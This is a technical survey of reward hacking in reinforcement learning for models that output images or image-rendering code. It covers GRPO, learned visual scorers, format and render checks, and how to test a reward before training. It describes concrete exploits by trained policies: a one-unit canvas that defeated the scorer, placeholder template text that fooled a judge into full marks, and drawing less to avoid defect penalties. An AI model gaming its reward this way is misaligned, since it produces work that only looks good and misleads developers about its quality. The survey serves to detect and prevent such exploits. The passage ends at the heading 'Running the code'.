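# Guarding against reward exploitation in reinforcement learning from learned visual rewards

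## How training on visual rewards works and what counts as an exploit

Reinforcement learning from visual rewards trains models whose output ends up as a picture. The model makes many attempts at the same task, a scorer gives each picture a number, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer is often a trained model, for example an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers) or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). Trained scorers make mistakes, and when training steers the model toward those mistakes, the score rises while the quality of the pictures stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward exploitation.

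The model being trained is the *policy*, and each attempt it produces is a *rollout*. Policies trained on visual rewards work in two settings. In the first, the policy writes code and a separate program, the renderer, turns that code into an image. *UniCoder* (2026) treats charts, web pages and SVG graphics (a text format that describes shapes, colours and positions) as one problem, in which the policy is given an image and an instruction and must write code whose rendering matches the image. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds tables, which the policy transcribes into Markdown.

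In the second setting, the policy generates the image directly, without code. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the text-to-image model Janus-Pro this way in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. A text prompt usually comes without a target image, so the scorer has to estimate how much people would like the generated image or how well it fits the prompt.

### Why supervised training misses the picture

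A code-writing policy normally starts with supervised training on pairs of images and correct code. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x)$$

where $x$ is the input image, $s_1,\dots,s_L$ are the tokens (short pieces of text) of the reference code, $s_{<l}$ are the tokens before position $l$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. At each position the model receives the correct code so far, and the loss measures how little probability it put on the correct next token. The renderer never runs.

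So the loss doesn't measure how an error looks. A wrong digit in a coordinate can produce about the same loss whether it shifts a line by a pixel or moves it off the canvas. Two different programs can also draw the same picture, but the loss counts one of them as wrong. Training also differs from use, where the model continues from its own earlier tokens rather than from correct ones. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, report that supervised SVG models drift, invent content or fall into loops on complex images.

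A language model writes SVG code by picking discrete tokens, and a gradient cannot pass through those choices. The visual error of the rendered image therefore cannot be backpropagated into the model, even with a differentiable SVG renderer such as DiffVG, the standard one. These renderers work when a program adjusts continuous quantities, such as the position of a curve's control point. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only the score of the finished picture and the probability the policy gave to the tokens it wrote.

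Training on visual rewards can greatly improve a model's output. Rodriguez and colleagues first trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1.7 million image–SVG pairs, then ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning on about 16,000 images. Pixel error on their hard test set fell from 8.60 to 4.01. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage reduced the error only to 14.23, since a policy that can barely write SVG produces few attempts worth reinforcing.

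The gradient is less of an obstacle in direct image generation, where some methods pass the reward model's gradient straight into the image generator. Hong and colleagues relay a hypothesis from earlier work that this makes exploitation easier, because the gradient gives the optimiser the exact pixel changes that raise the score.

### One training step

A single step for rendered code runs as follows, with the settings of Rodriguez and colleagues as the example.

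1. The policy samples a group of rollouts for the same input. They used 64 rollouts for each of 32 images, or 2,048 per step, and sampled at a fairly high temperature so that the attempts would differ.
2. A parser extracts the code from each rollout. A *format check* tests whether the output has the required structure.
3. The renderer runs the code. A *render check* tests whether a picture comes out.
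4. The scorer compares the picture with the target and returns a *fidelity score*. Together with any other terms this makes up the rollout's reward.
5. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group.
6. The optimiser changes the weights so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more probable and those of below-average rollouts less so.

Direct image generation skips the parser and the renderer. The rest is the same.

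The usual algorithm for the last two items is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that network with the group's own average. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

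$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four attempts at a chart score 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70, their differences from the mean are +0.10, 0, 0 and −0.10. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the best and worst attempts advantages of about +1.4 and −1.4. Scores of 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799 would produce exactly the same advantages. A difference of 0.001, which may well be noise in a learned scorer, then affects the policy as strongly as a difference of 0.10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this magnification among the causes of reward hacking in image generators.

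Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for dropping it because it gives extra weight to inputs where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with a group of eight rollouts that splits seven to one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the division multiplies that group's advantages by about 3, compared with 2 for an even split. Rodriguez and colleagues only subtract the mean.

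The advantage depends only on differences in reward within the group. If every rollout gets the same reward, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from the group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). An exploit that has spread to every rollout is therefore stable, because the group has no attempt without it for comparison, and even if one turned up, it would score lower.

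The advantage also applies equally to every token of a rollout, so a line of code that exploits the scorer gets the same credit as the rest of the program, and so does a bad line in an otherwise good drawing. *IR4RL* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by also rendering unfinished prefixes of the code and comparing them with the input image.

### The objective and its two brakes

The advantage goes into the objective that the optimiser maximises:

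$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training inputs $x$ and the rollouts $o_1,\dots,o_G$ sampled for each.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the slightly older copy that sampled the group.
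- $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid x)$ measures how much more or less probable rollout $i$ has become since sampling.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range: $\mathrm{clip}$ holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the supervised model.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part.
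- $\beta$ is the weight of that *KL penalty*.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the value Rodriguez and colleagues used, a good rollout stops contributing to the update once it is 1.4 times as probable as when the old policy sampled it. But the old policy is itself updated during training, so many small changes can still add up to a large one. Only the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed starting point.

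The original version in *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio token by token and averages over the length of each rollout. It estimates the divergence at each token as $u - \log u - 1$, with $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, and sets $\beta$ to 0.04. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that, because of the averaging, a long bad output takes a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one. This is awkward for a policy that writes SVG, because a failed attempt can loop until it reaches the token limit.

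The same paper gives the standard reason for having a KL penalty. Developers train a reward model on outputs from the reference policy, so the model is accurate for similar outputs, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. If the reward is a rule that checks a mathematical answer, it stays accurate however much the policy changes, and developers often drop the penalty. By this reasoning, a learned visual reward needs the penalty, but practice varies. Liu and colleagues include it, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero after finding that the reward then climbed further. They suggest that the range of plausible SVG programs for a given image is already narrow.

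### When a gap in the reward becomes an exploit

The training reward for output $y$ on input $x$ is $r(x,y)$. A second function, $r^*(x,y)$, measures how well the output does what the developer actually wants, but nobody can compute it easily. The two always differ somewhere. An exploit is a behaviour that raises $r$ while $r^*$ stays the same or falls.

The gap becomes an exploit only when training shifts the policy toward charts that score too highly. If a supervised model happens to draw a bad chart that scores well, that is a scoring error. A reward with known blind spots can still do a lot of good. Liu and colleagues show a chart with errors in the colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis that scores above 0.99 on similarity under the image encoder DINO, and they interpret the flattening reward curve of a DINO-trained policy as a sign of reward hacking. Yet in their own results,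 training on that reward raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's score on the chart benchmark ChartMimic from 69.6 to 76.1, compared with 78.0 for their purpose-built reward. A flat curve and a few overrated charts alone do not establish that the policy has learned to exploit the reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true one. It calls a reward *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all policies that choose with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, so a developer cannot expect to find a scorer good enough to make safeguards unnecessary.

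In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set a more usable threshold. They start from a base policy under which the training reward and the true reward correlate, and define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. A run that ends in mediocre outputs does not count if they are no worse than the base policy's. In the pipelines described here, the supervised checkpoint is the natural base policy.

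This criterion is stricter than the definition above, and some runs clearly meet only the broader definition. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about charts with a reward based only on format. The reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy 1.1-fold, while quality ratings from a judge model declined. Whether Laidlaw and colleagues would call this hacking depends on whether accuracy or the judge's rating is used as the true reward. The broader definition is safer for someone running the training, because a reward that rises without serving its purpose is worth investigating before the outputs become worse than they were at the start.

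### Validity is not fidelity

*Validity* means that the output has the required structure and renders. *Fidelity* means that the picture matches the target or the request. Confusing the two leads people to credit a render check with stopping exploits when all it did was stop crashes. Three failures need separating, here for a policy that copies a logo into SVG:

| Failure | Example | Fidelity score | Can a format or render check detect it? |
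|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | The code breaks off inside a tag and nothing renders | None | Yes |
| Valid but poor output | The logo renders with the wrong shapes | Low | No, but the low score already discourages it |
| Valid, poor and high-scoring output | The code declares a canvas one unit wide and one unit high | High | No |

The tiny canvas is a real case from Rodriguez and colleagues. Their pipeline took the rendering size from the policy's own code and shrank the target to match, so a tiny canvas left almost no detail to compare. The file still parses and renders. Because the weakness was in the resizing step before the comparison, "the reward" has to include the whole process that turns the policy's text into a score, not only the scoring model at the end.

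Format and render checks test the output text and whether the program ran, but not what the picture shows. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a policy to write chart code, the format reward is 1 if the output contains a reasoning passage followed by a Python block, and 0 otherwise. *Chart2SVG* (2026) gives a validity reward when the SVG parses and renders, separate from the visual reward. Even a rule that compares the chart's contents can miss visual faults. *MM-ReCoder* shows a chart with overlapping, hard-to-read text that earns a perfect 1 from a rule comparing chart type, layout, text and colour.

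The checks still catch many failures early in training. Before reinforcement learning, about 18% of the chart programs that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct wrote for Liu and colleagues' main chart test failed to run. The checks catch almost nothing in direct image generation, because practically every output is a valid image file, including the images with distorted limbs and merged objects that Hong and colleagues found under every reward they trained on.

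In rendered code, GRPO also limits how long a check can influence training. Suppose every program that renders earns a bonus of 1. While some rollouts in a group crash, the bonus favors the ones that render. Once all of them render, it adds 1 to every reward and 1 to the mean, so it cancels out of the advantage. From then on, which rollouts the policy imitates depends only on the fidelity score, including any errors the score fails to detect.

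## Choosing a visual reward for rendered code and testing it before training

Different fidelity scores miss different errors. Some compare the policy's code with reference code, while others compare the rendered picture with the target. A score that works well for icons can ruin a policy that transcribes tables.

### Comparing code

The simplest scores ignore the picture. Edit distance counts the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference. For tables the usual choice is Tree-Edit-Distance Similarity (TEDS), which treats each table as a tree of rows and cells:

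$$\mathrm{TEDS}(T_a,T_b) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(T_a,T_b)}{\max(|T_a|,|T_b|)}$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree, and $\mathrm{EditDist}$ is the smallest total weight of edits that turn one tree into the other. A table with ten rows and five columns has about 60 nodes, so a completely wrong number in one cell lowers the score by less than 0.02. Liu and colleagues show a table that scores 0.92 although its header hierarchy and some of its numbers are wrong. Like the supervised loss, text comparison penalizes correct output that uses different code. It also needs reference code, which most real images lack.

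A developer can instead compare what the programs draw. *MM-ReCoder* runs the generated and reference programs with the drawing functions in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, altered to record each call. The reward is the average of four comparisons: chart type, text, colour, and the number of rows and columns of subplots. The record includes the words of each label but not whether another label covers them, which is why the chart with overlapping text scored a perfect 1. The comparisons don't measure the data either, so a bar chart with the right labels, colours and axes but the wrong bar heights could also score 1.

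Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization*, the paper behind UniCoder, use a small language model to read the code and list attributes such as text labels and colours. Their attribute reward is the share of the reference's attributes that the output also contains:

$$R_{\mathrm{attr}} = \frac{|A_{\mathrm{gen}}\cap A_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{|A_{\mathrm{ref}}|}$$

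The formula divides by the reference count, so it doesn't penalise extra labels and colours. The language model receives only the code, so it may well count a label that lies outside the canvas. Zheng and colleagues report neither exploit, but both are easy to test by hand before training.

### Comparing pixels

Mean squared error averages the squared difference between corresponding pixels. PSNR puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, and SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. All three can penalise a harmless change more than a serious one. If the policy draws a chart correctly but makes the margin a few pixels wider, the thin lines no longer line up with those in the target image, while a wrong digit on an axis changes only a few dozen pixels. Zheng and colleagues argue that this noise penalises structurally correct code for differences that people can't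 see.

Pixel scores can also be too high for an empty picture. If 95% of a chart is white, a blank canvas matches it on 95% of the pixels. *Chart2SVG* includes foreground IoU, which avoids this by dividing the area that both drawings cover by the area that either covers, so a blank canvas scores zero. The paper combines this measure with SSIM and PSNR, on the grounds that a chart depends more on exact geometry than on general resemblance.

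Still, pixel error is a reasonable reward for simple vector graphics, where position matters and there is little text. *IR4RL* trained an SVG policy on a squared error that ignores the images' overall intensity scale. The policy improved on its supervised starting point across the reconstruction metrics, including ones that don't compare pixels, and human raters preferred its drawings to the baselines'. For TikZ, a LaTeX language for diagrams, *IR4RL* instead used a similarity score called SelfSim, because earlier work had found that it correlates with human judgement of scientific figures.

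### Comparing encoder features

With $\phi$ for the encoder, the reward is usually the cosine of the angle between the two images' feature vectors:

$$s(x,\hat y)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\hat y)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(\hat y)\|}$$

CLIP was trained to match images to captions, DINO to give similar features to different views of one image, and DreamSim on people's judgements of which images look alike. The training of CLIP and DINO explains their weakness, because it rewards an encoder for ignoring small changes that leave the subject the same. Shifting a photograph of a dog by ten pixels doesn't change its subject, but making a bar in a chart ten pixels taller changes the number it represents.

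In two examples from Zheng and colleagues, CLIP gives a chart with wrong axis labels and shifted data points a score of 0.91 against its target, and a web page with wrong prices and product names a score of 0.94. They conclude that such a reward teaches the policy to prioritize style over data. Liu and colleagues' finding that DINO scored a faulty chart above 0.99 is consistent with this conclusion.

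Zheng and colleagues' ablation gives weaker evidence against coarse rewards than their critique suggests. When they removed the attribute reward and kept CLIP as the fidelity score, the policy's low-level score on ChartMimic still rose from 63.4 to 70.4, and its score on the SVG benchmark UniSVG rose from 70.7 to 76.2. With the full reward, the scores reached 76.1 and 82.3. Training on the coarse reward therefore didn't make the policy worse, but CLIP probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since this version apparently still inserted reference programs into groups where every rollout did badly.

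Encoder scores also stay well above zero, even for poor images. *Back2Struct* (2026), which trains a policy to turn diagrams into SVG, notes that even a picture without content gets some DINOv2 similarity to the target. It measures similarity against a baseline so that blank and sparse drawings score close to zero. The baseline matters mainly while some rollouts crash and score zero, because without it a blank canvas would score much higher than a crash.

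The best evidence for encoder rewards comes from *CodingDINO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write web pages, SVG, 3D scenes and animations, using a reward that combines frozen DINO features with agreement in relative depth. Submissions that fail to render get zero. Compared with the supervised checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised the visual score on a web-page benchmark from 0.868 to 0.922. On a 3D benchmark, Chamfer distance, a measure of geometric error, fell from 0.273 to 0.021. The Chamfer result matters more because many of the paper's other metrics are encoder similarities, which share the reward's weaknesses. The drop is so large that part of it probably comes from fewer programs failing. The policy also looks at its own renders and revises them, which helps whatever the reward is.

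So an encoder reward is defensible when the meaning of the rendered image depends mostly on shape and overall appearance, but it is a poor choice when the meaning depends mostly on a few characters.

### Asking a general vision-language judge

A vision-language model can read labels, and a developer can tell it what to look for. In *Learning Only with Images*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge doesn't need to be good at the policy's task, because checking a rendered chart against its target is easier than writing the code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 72-billion-parameter judge. The policy's overall ChartMimic score rose from 38.2 to 64.4, while the judge scored 47.3 when it wrote chart code itself.

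This is good evidence that a policy can surpass its judge, but weaker evidence that training with the judge's reward made its charts more accurate. Programs that crash score zero on ChartMimic, and the share of programs that ran rose from 69% to 98%. Dividing the overall score by that share gives a rough score for the programs that ran. This rises from 55 to 66, while a model with supervised training on the same benchmark reaches 87. The comparison favours the supervised model, since only 69% of its programs ran and those were probably the easier ones. However, the supervised model also scored higher on chart type and colour before this adjustment.

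On a second benchmark, Plot2Code, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's average rating of the charts that ran fell from 4.82 to 4.61 out of 10 after training. They suggest the average fell because the trained policy now gets harder charts to run, which is plausible. The judge's score also had a weight of only 0.2, against 0.8 for correct format and 1.0 for using the rendering tool, so this training run is weak evidence about judges either way.

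*MM-ReCoder* offers a cleaner comparison. It varied the relative weights of its rule-based reward and a judge that grades six aspects of the chart, including data and clarity, while keeping the format reward's weight at 0.1.

| Weight of rules | Weight of judge | Low-level score (rules) | High-level score (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
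| 0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

Training on either reward alone left the policy weak on the other measure. A judge weight of 0.1 was enough to recover most of the loss in the GPT-4o score while barely lowering the rule score. Neither measure is independent of training, because the low-level score is the rule reward itself and GPT-4o grades much as the training judge does. The judge also required substantial compute, occupying 32 GPUs in addition to the 128 used for the training run.

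The instructions given to the scoring model matter as much as the choice of model. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) uses a separate four-part rubric for each of 15 kinds of image, from charts to chemical structures. If one of the two most important parts scores too low, the rubric caps the total, so a neat layout can't make up for wrong content. These scores tracked the ratings of four human annotators more closely than scores from a generic rubric, SSIM, PSNR, CLIP, DreamSim or a newer embedding model. *Vision2Code* used the scores to select examples for supervised training, and nobody has yet shown that the rubrics remain reliable when a policy optimises against them.

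When the policy works from a text request, there is no target to compare with, so developers have often used CLIP or models that predict aesthetic ratings. *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scores transfer poorly from photographs to stylised vector art and that training on them leads to reward hacking. It replaces them with a rubric that turns each request into six specific items, which a judge marks one by one. The rubric score rose from 0.432 to 0.693 on illustrations and from 0.395 to 0.683 on icons. Because the policy trained on this kind of score, the increase on its own mainly shows that the training succeeded in optimising it.

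### Visual-ERM: a reward model that lists errors

General judges are poor at spotting small differences between two charts, as the tests below show. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a specialised judge, Visual-ERM, which compares the target with the rendered output and lists the discrepancies.

The training data comes from pairs of images, starting with images whose correct code was known. For some pairs, GPT-5-mini and the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B altered the correct code to introduce errors from a fixed list of types. For others, the errors arose naturally from running the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on the original images. The deliberate errors give broad coverage, while the natural ones resemble what a policy produces early in training, especially here, because Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct is also the main policy in the experiments.

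The teacher model, GPT-5-mini, then listed every visible discrepancy in each chart pair, with its category, location, description and severity. The chart categories are structure, data, text and style; tables and SVGs have their own categories. Severity 1 is a minor flaw, such as a slightly different shade. Severity 2 affects readability, such as a missing axis label. Severity 3 means the picture is factually wrong or broken, such as a reversed trend. Automatic checks removed discrepancies that referred to regions absent from the picture or conflicted with the structure of the correct code.

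The resulting dataset had 104,000 chart, 125,000 table and 111,000 SVG examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on all of them for three epochs, using the standard next-token loss on the annotation text.

To get a reward, they add up the severities $s_k$ of the $K$ discrepancies in a rollout and divide by the largest total in the batch:

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k,\qquad r_{\mathrm{VERM}}=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(1-\frac{S}{\max_j S^{(j)}+\epsilon},\,0,\,1\right)$$

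The maximum runs over the rollouts $j$ for the same task, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A chart with one error of each severity has a total of 6. If the worst chart among these rollouts has a total of 12, the reward is 0.5. If the worst has 24, the same chart gets 0.75. This rescaling hardly affects learning from the score itself, since GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the scale. But it changes the score's weight relative to any other reward term, and it makes the reward curve hard to read.

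The sum has a weakness too, since it penalizes three slightly wrong shades as much as one reversed trend. And if the model described an empty chart as a single critical error, "all data missing", the chart would get a penalty of 3 and beat a nearly complete one with four minor flaws. Liu and colleagues don't report this happening. But *GVR-Coder* (2026), which scores SVG diagrams by subtracting for each visual defect, warns that a policy can similarly avoid layout errors by drawing less. It therefore adds a reward for using about as many drawing elements as the reference.

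Visual-ERM adds little training time despite its size. A training step took 0.17 hours with Visual-ERM, compared with 0.15 with text rules and 0.24 with a DINO model. The DINO model was slower, despite having a fraction of the parameters, because its pipeline cut each image into many patches to get enough precision.

### What training on each reward did

Liu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with different rewards. VinciCoder-8B-SFT, the second starting model, already had specialised training in writing code from images. The figures are average or overall benchmark scores, where higher is better.

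| Task | Starting model | Before | DINO reward | TEDS reward | Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.6 | 76.1 | – | 78.0 |
| Charts | VinciCoder-8B-SFT | 67.4 | 72.5 | – | 77.5 |
| Tables | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 76.8 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| SVG | VinciCoder-8B-SFT | 87.9 | 86.3 | – | 91.6 |

Visual-ERM performs best in every comparison. DINO training still improved both chart policies, although Liu and colleagues call the rising scores under the DINO and text rewards "illusory". The DINO curve, whose flattening they read as reward hacking, may have flattened because the score had little room left to rise, if a chart with several visible errors already scores close to 1. The Visual-ERM curve kept rising, but its shape isn't comparable with that of a fixed score because the reward measures each output against the worst one in its batch.

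The chart gains under both rewards also need correcting for crashes. When the task was to reproduce a given chart, the share of programs that ran rose from 82% to 91% with DINO and to 93% with Visual-ERM. Dividing the scores by those shares, as above, gives about 82 for the starting model, 84 for DINO and 86 for Visual-ERM. In the other half of the benchmark, where the policy draws a new chart in a given style, the corrected scores are 82.5, 82.7 and 83.6. Most of the improvement under either reward therefore came from fewer programs crashing, an improvement that almost any reward giving zero to crashed programs should produce. After the correction, Visual-ERM's advantage in fidelity is about one or two points.

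The strongest evidence against DINO comes from tables, where all seven measures got worse and the average fell 11.5 points below the starting model. The encoder represents a page of small text in a grid in much the same way whichever digits it contains. This was exploitation in the strict sense only if the DINO reward rose during that run, and the published curves cover only charts. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, because training on the reward made the model worse at tables either way.

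The TEDS run is more informative because its training reward rose steadily. TEDS improved by only 0.3 points on each of the two main test sets, while normalised edit distance, another text measure, worsened from 23.2 to 31.6 on one and from 26.9 to 35.3 on the other, though the score on a separate table test rose from 75.3 to 78.6. The rising reward and nearly flat TEDS on the main test sets could reflect overfitting to the training tables, but the worse edit distance suggests that the policy also lost accuracy that TEDS barely measures.

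On SVG, the DINO-trained policy's CLIP similarity rose slightly, from 92.5 to 92.7, while its SSIM fell from 81.1 to 76.9. The drawings still depicted the right thing but less exactly, as one would expect when the reward comes from a semantic encoder.

### Testing a reward before training

It is better to discover that a reward ignores digits before a full training run. Liu and colleagues also built a test set for judges, VC-RewardBench, which contains 1,335 image pairs: 595 of charts, 442 of SVG drawings and 298 of tables. Three commercial models annotated 4,500 candidate pairs, and human reviewers then merged the lists and removed ambiguous cases.

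The judge under test lists the discrepancies it finds in each pair. A separate language model matches that list one to one against the reference list. Precision $P$ is the share of the judge's reported errors that are real, recall $R$ is the share of real errors that it reported, and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A strict version counts only close matches, and a lenient one also accepts partial matches. The third metric is the Pearson correlation between the judge's total severity for a pair and the reference total. All three appear below on a scale where 100 is perfect.

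| Judge | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 | Severity correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 5.3 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 29.5 | 32.4 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 35.0 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 37.8 | 40.9 | 59.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 40.6 | 43.4 | 53.4 |
| Visual-ERM | 42.1 | 44.7 | 58.4 |

Specialised training turns an 8-billion-parameter model that is nearly useless at judging small differences into the best judge on the list. Its F1 of 42 is still modest. If precision and recall were equal, the judge would miss 58% of the real errors, and 58% of the errors it reported would be wrong. Its strict F1 is lowest for SVG, at 28.3, and highest for tables, at 56.4.

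The severity correlation matters more for reinforcement learning because the reward uses only the total. On this measure, Visual-ERM is level with the commercial models. Its correlation of 0.58 means that its totals account for about a third of the variation in the reference totals. On tables alone it reaches 74.8, far ahead of every other judge, while GPT-5.2 does slightly better on charts.

GPT-5-mini labelled Visual-ERM's training data and was one of the benchmark's three annotators, which complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues write that it plays no role in evaluation, yet their main results are identical to those they report with GPT-5-mini as the matching model. The choice of matching model is not a serious concern, because the strict F1 stayed between 40.8 and 43.0 with three other models. The effect of the shared annotator is harder to rule out, since a judge that learned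 GPT-5-mini's labelling patterns may agree with labels that GPT-5-mini helped produce.

The labels also miss some errors. For one table example in the paper, the label lists eight errors with a total severity of 13, but it omits the misspellings "Japn" and "United Kingdm" and two swapped cells in another row. If other labels are equally incomplete, some of the errors the benchmark counts as false alarms are real.

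There is a little evidence that benchmark scores predict training results. A version of Visual-ERM trained only on tables had a severity correlation of 68.8 on tables, compared with 74.8 for the version trained on all three domains. As rewards for table training, they produced averages of 78.6 and 79.5. The version with the higher correlation also produced the higher average, but two versions are too few to establish a trend. A judge also needs testing on the domain where it will be used. In the same experiments, a version trained only on charts had a strict F1 of 17.2 on tables.

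A developer can use most of this with any reward, including one that produces only a number. The severity correlation needs one score per pair, so it also works for DINO, TEDS or pixel error, although Liu and colleagues report it only for judges that list errors. Periasami and colleagues add two useful checks. They introduced known errors into working programs and confirmed that their judge caught most of them, and they scored the same pictures repeatedly to see how much the scores varied. Their two judge models also ranked nine policies in the same order.

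Agreement on which policy is better is an easier test than GRPO sets, however, because one policy's attempts at the same image often share their mistakes. The closest test is to use such attempts:

1. Sample eight rollouts per image from the supervised checkpoint, for a hundred or so images, and have people compare pairs of renders for the same target. Count how often the reward prefers the same one.
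2. Score each render several times. If the random variation is as large as the real spread within a group, half the variance in the advantages is noise.
3. Change one digit, swap two series or reverse a trend, and check that the score falls. Then widen a margin or change the font smoothing, and check that it hardly moves.
4. Score a blank canvas, a half-finished drawing and an output with extra labels. None should come close to an honest attempt.
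5. Sample many more rollouts for a few images, perhaps 64 each, and look at the highest-scoring ones. Picking the best of 64 is a mild form of the pressure that training applies, and if the winners look worse than the runners-up, training will probably find the same weakness.

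## Writing the format check and the render check

Before the pipeline can score fidelity, it has to find the code in the policy's output, parse it, run it and confirm that it produced a picture that isn't blank. The tests that need the least compute should come first. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to write multi-page websites and ordered its checks this way. It tested the files without running anything, then installed the site's packages, built the site, started a local server and opened the pages in a browser. A site that failed the file tests or the build got a reward of 0 and was not sent to the vision-language judge, which saved compute.

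At every step, a check that is too lenient gives credit to useless output, while one that is too strict gives good output a low reward, and GRPO then makes good output less probable.

### Extracting and parsing the code

A format check usually requires a reasoning passage and a code block, each inside its own markers. *MM-ReCoder* matches the whole output against a single pattern with this structure. *ChartEditor* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that receives a chart image and a written instruction and writes code for the edited chart. Its format check is the step that extracts the reasoning and the code from the output, and the reward is 1 if the parser recovers both.

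The *ChartEditor* design is safer because the format check and the extractor use the same rules. With separate rules, an output can pass the check even though the extractor finds no code to run, or fail it even though its code works.

The most common failure is an output that reaches the token limit before the closing marker. A poorly written extractor may also run a draft program from the reasoning passage instead of the final one. A strict pattern can reject a correct chart because the policy added a polite sentence after the code.

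A lenient format check accepts any text between the right markers. The prompt in *MM-ReCoder* shows the required layout with the words "Your code" where the program should go. A policy that copied this layout verbatim would earn the format reward, even though Python would stop with a syntax error.

Something similar happened in *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trained a text policy to propose scientific ideas. The policy learned to fill the answer section with the template's placeholder, "... your answer here ...". The judge had the correct abstract in its context, so it filled in the missing idea itself, compared that idea with the abstract and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs and then climbed to almost 1 by epoch 11. The researchers found the cause by reading samples that had scored 1, and they fixed it by changing the judge. A visual judge that sees the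 target could make the same mistake. Rejecting any block that repeats the prompt's template takes almost no extra work.

Format errors can also keep a policy from learning at all. In Chen and colleagues' *Learning Only with Images*, the policy could call a tool that rendered its draft and described the differences from the target. The untrained policy often wrote these calls incorrectly for charts, and the more it tried, the more malformed output it produced. The researchers first had to train it on 1,913 example dialogues. The same model needed no such preparation for web pages, so the failure rate is worth measuring on each task before training.

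Parsing follows extraction. *CommerceVibe* (2026), which trains a policy to design product advertisements in HTML, gives malformed or incomplete HTML a negative reward before rendering. A separate test is necessary because browsers are built to tolerate bad HTML. If a page breaks off halfway, the browser closes the open tags and displays whatever came before. The picture then looks like a short page and doesn't show that the policy ran out of tokens. *WebVibe* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore explicitly requires pages to be complete in its render check for interactive websites.

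For larger projects, the parser must check more. *WebGen-R1* checks the site's structure, whether the required files and commands are present, and details such as the fields of the package file. It also reduces the number of possible failures by supplying a working template, so the policy never writes the build configuration or the basic routing.

### Running the code

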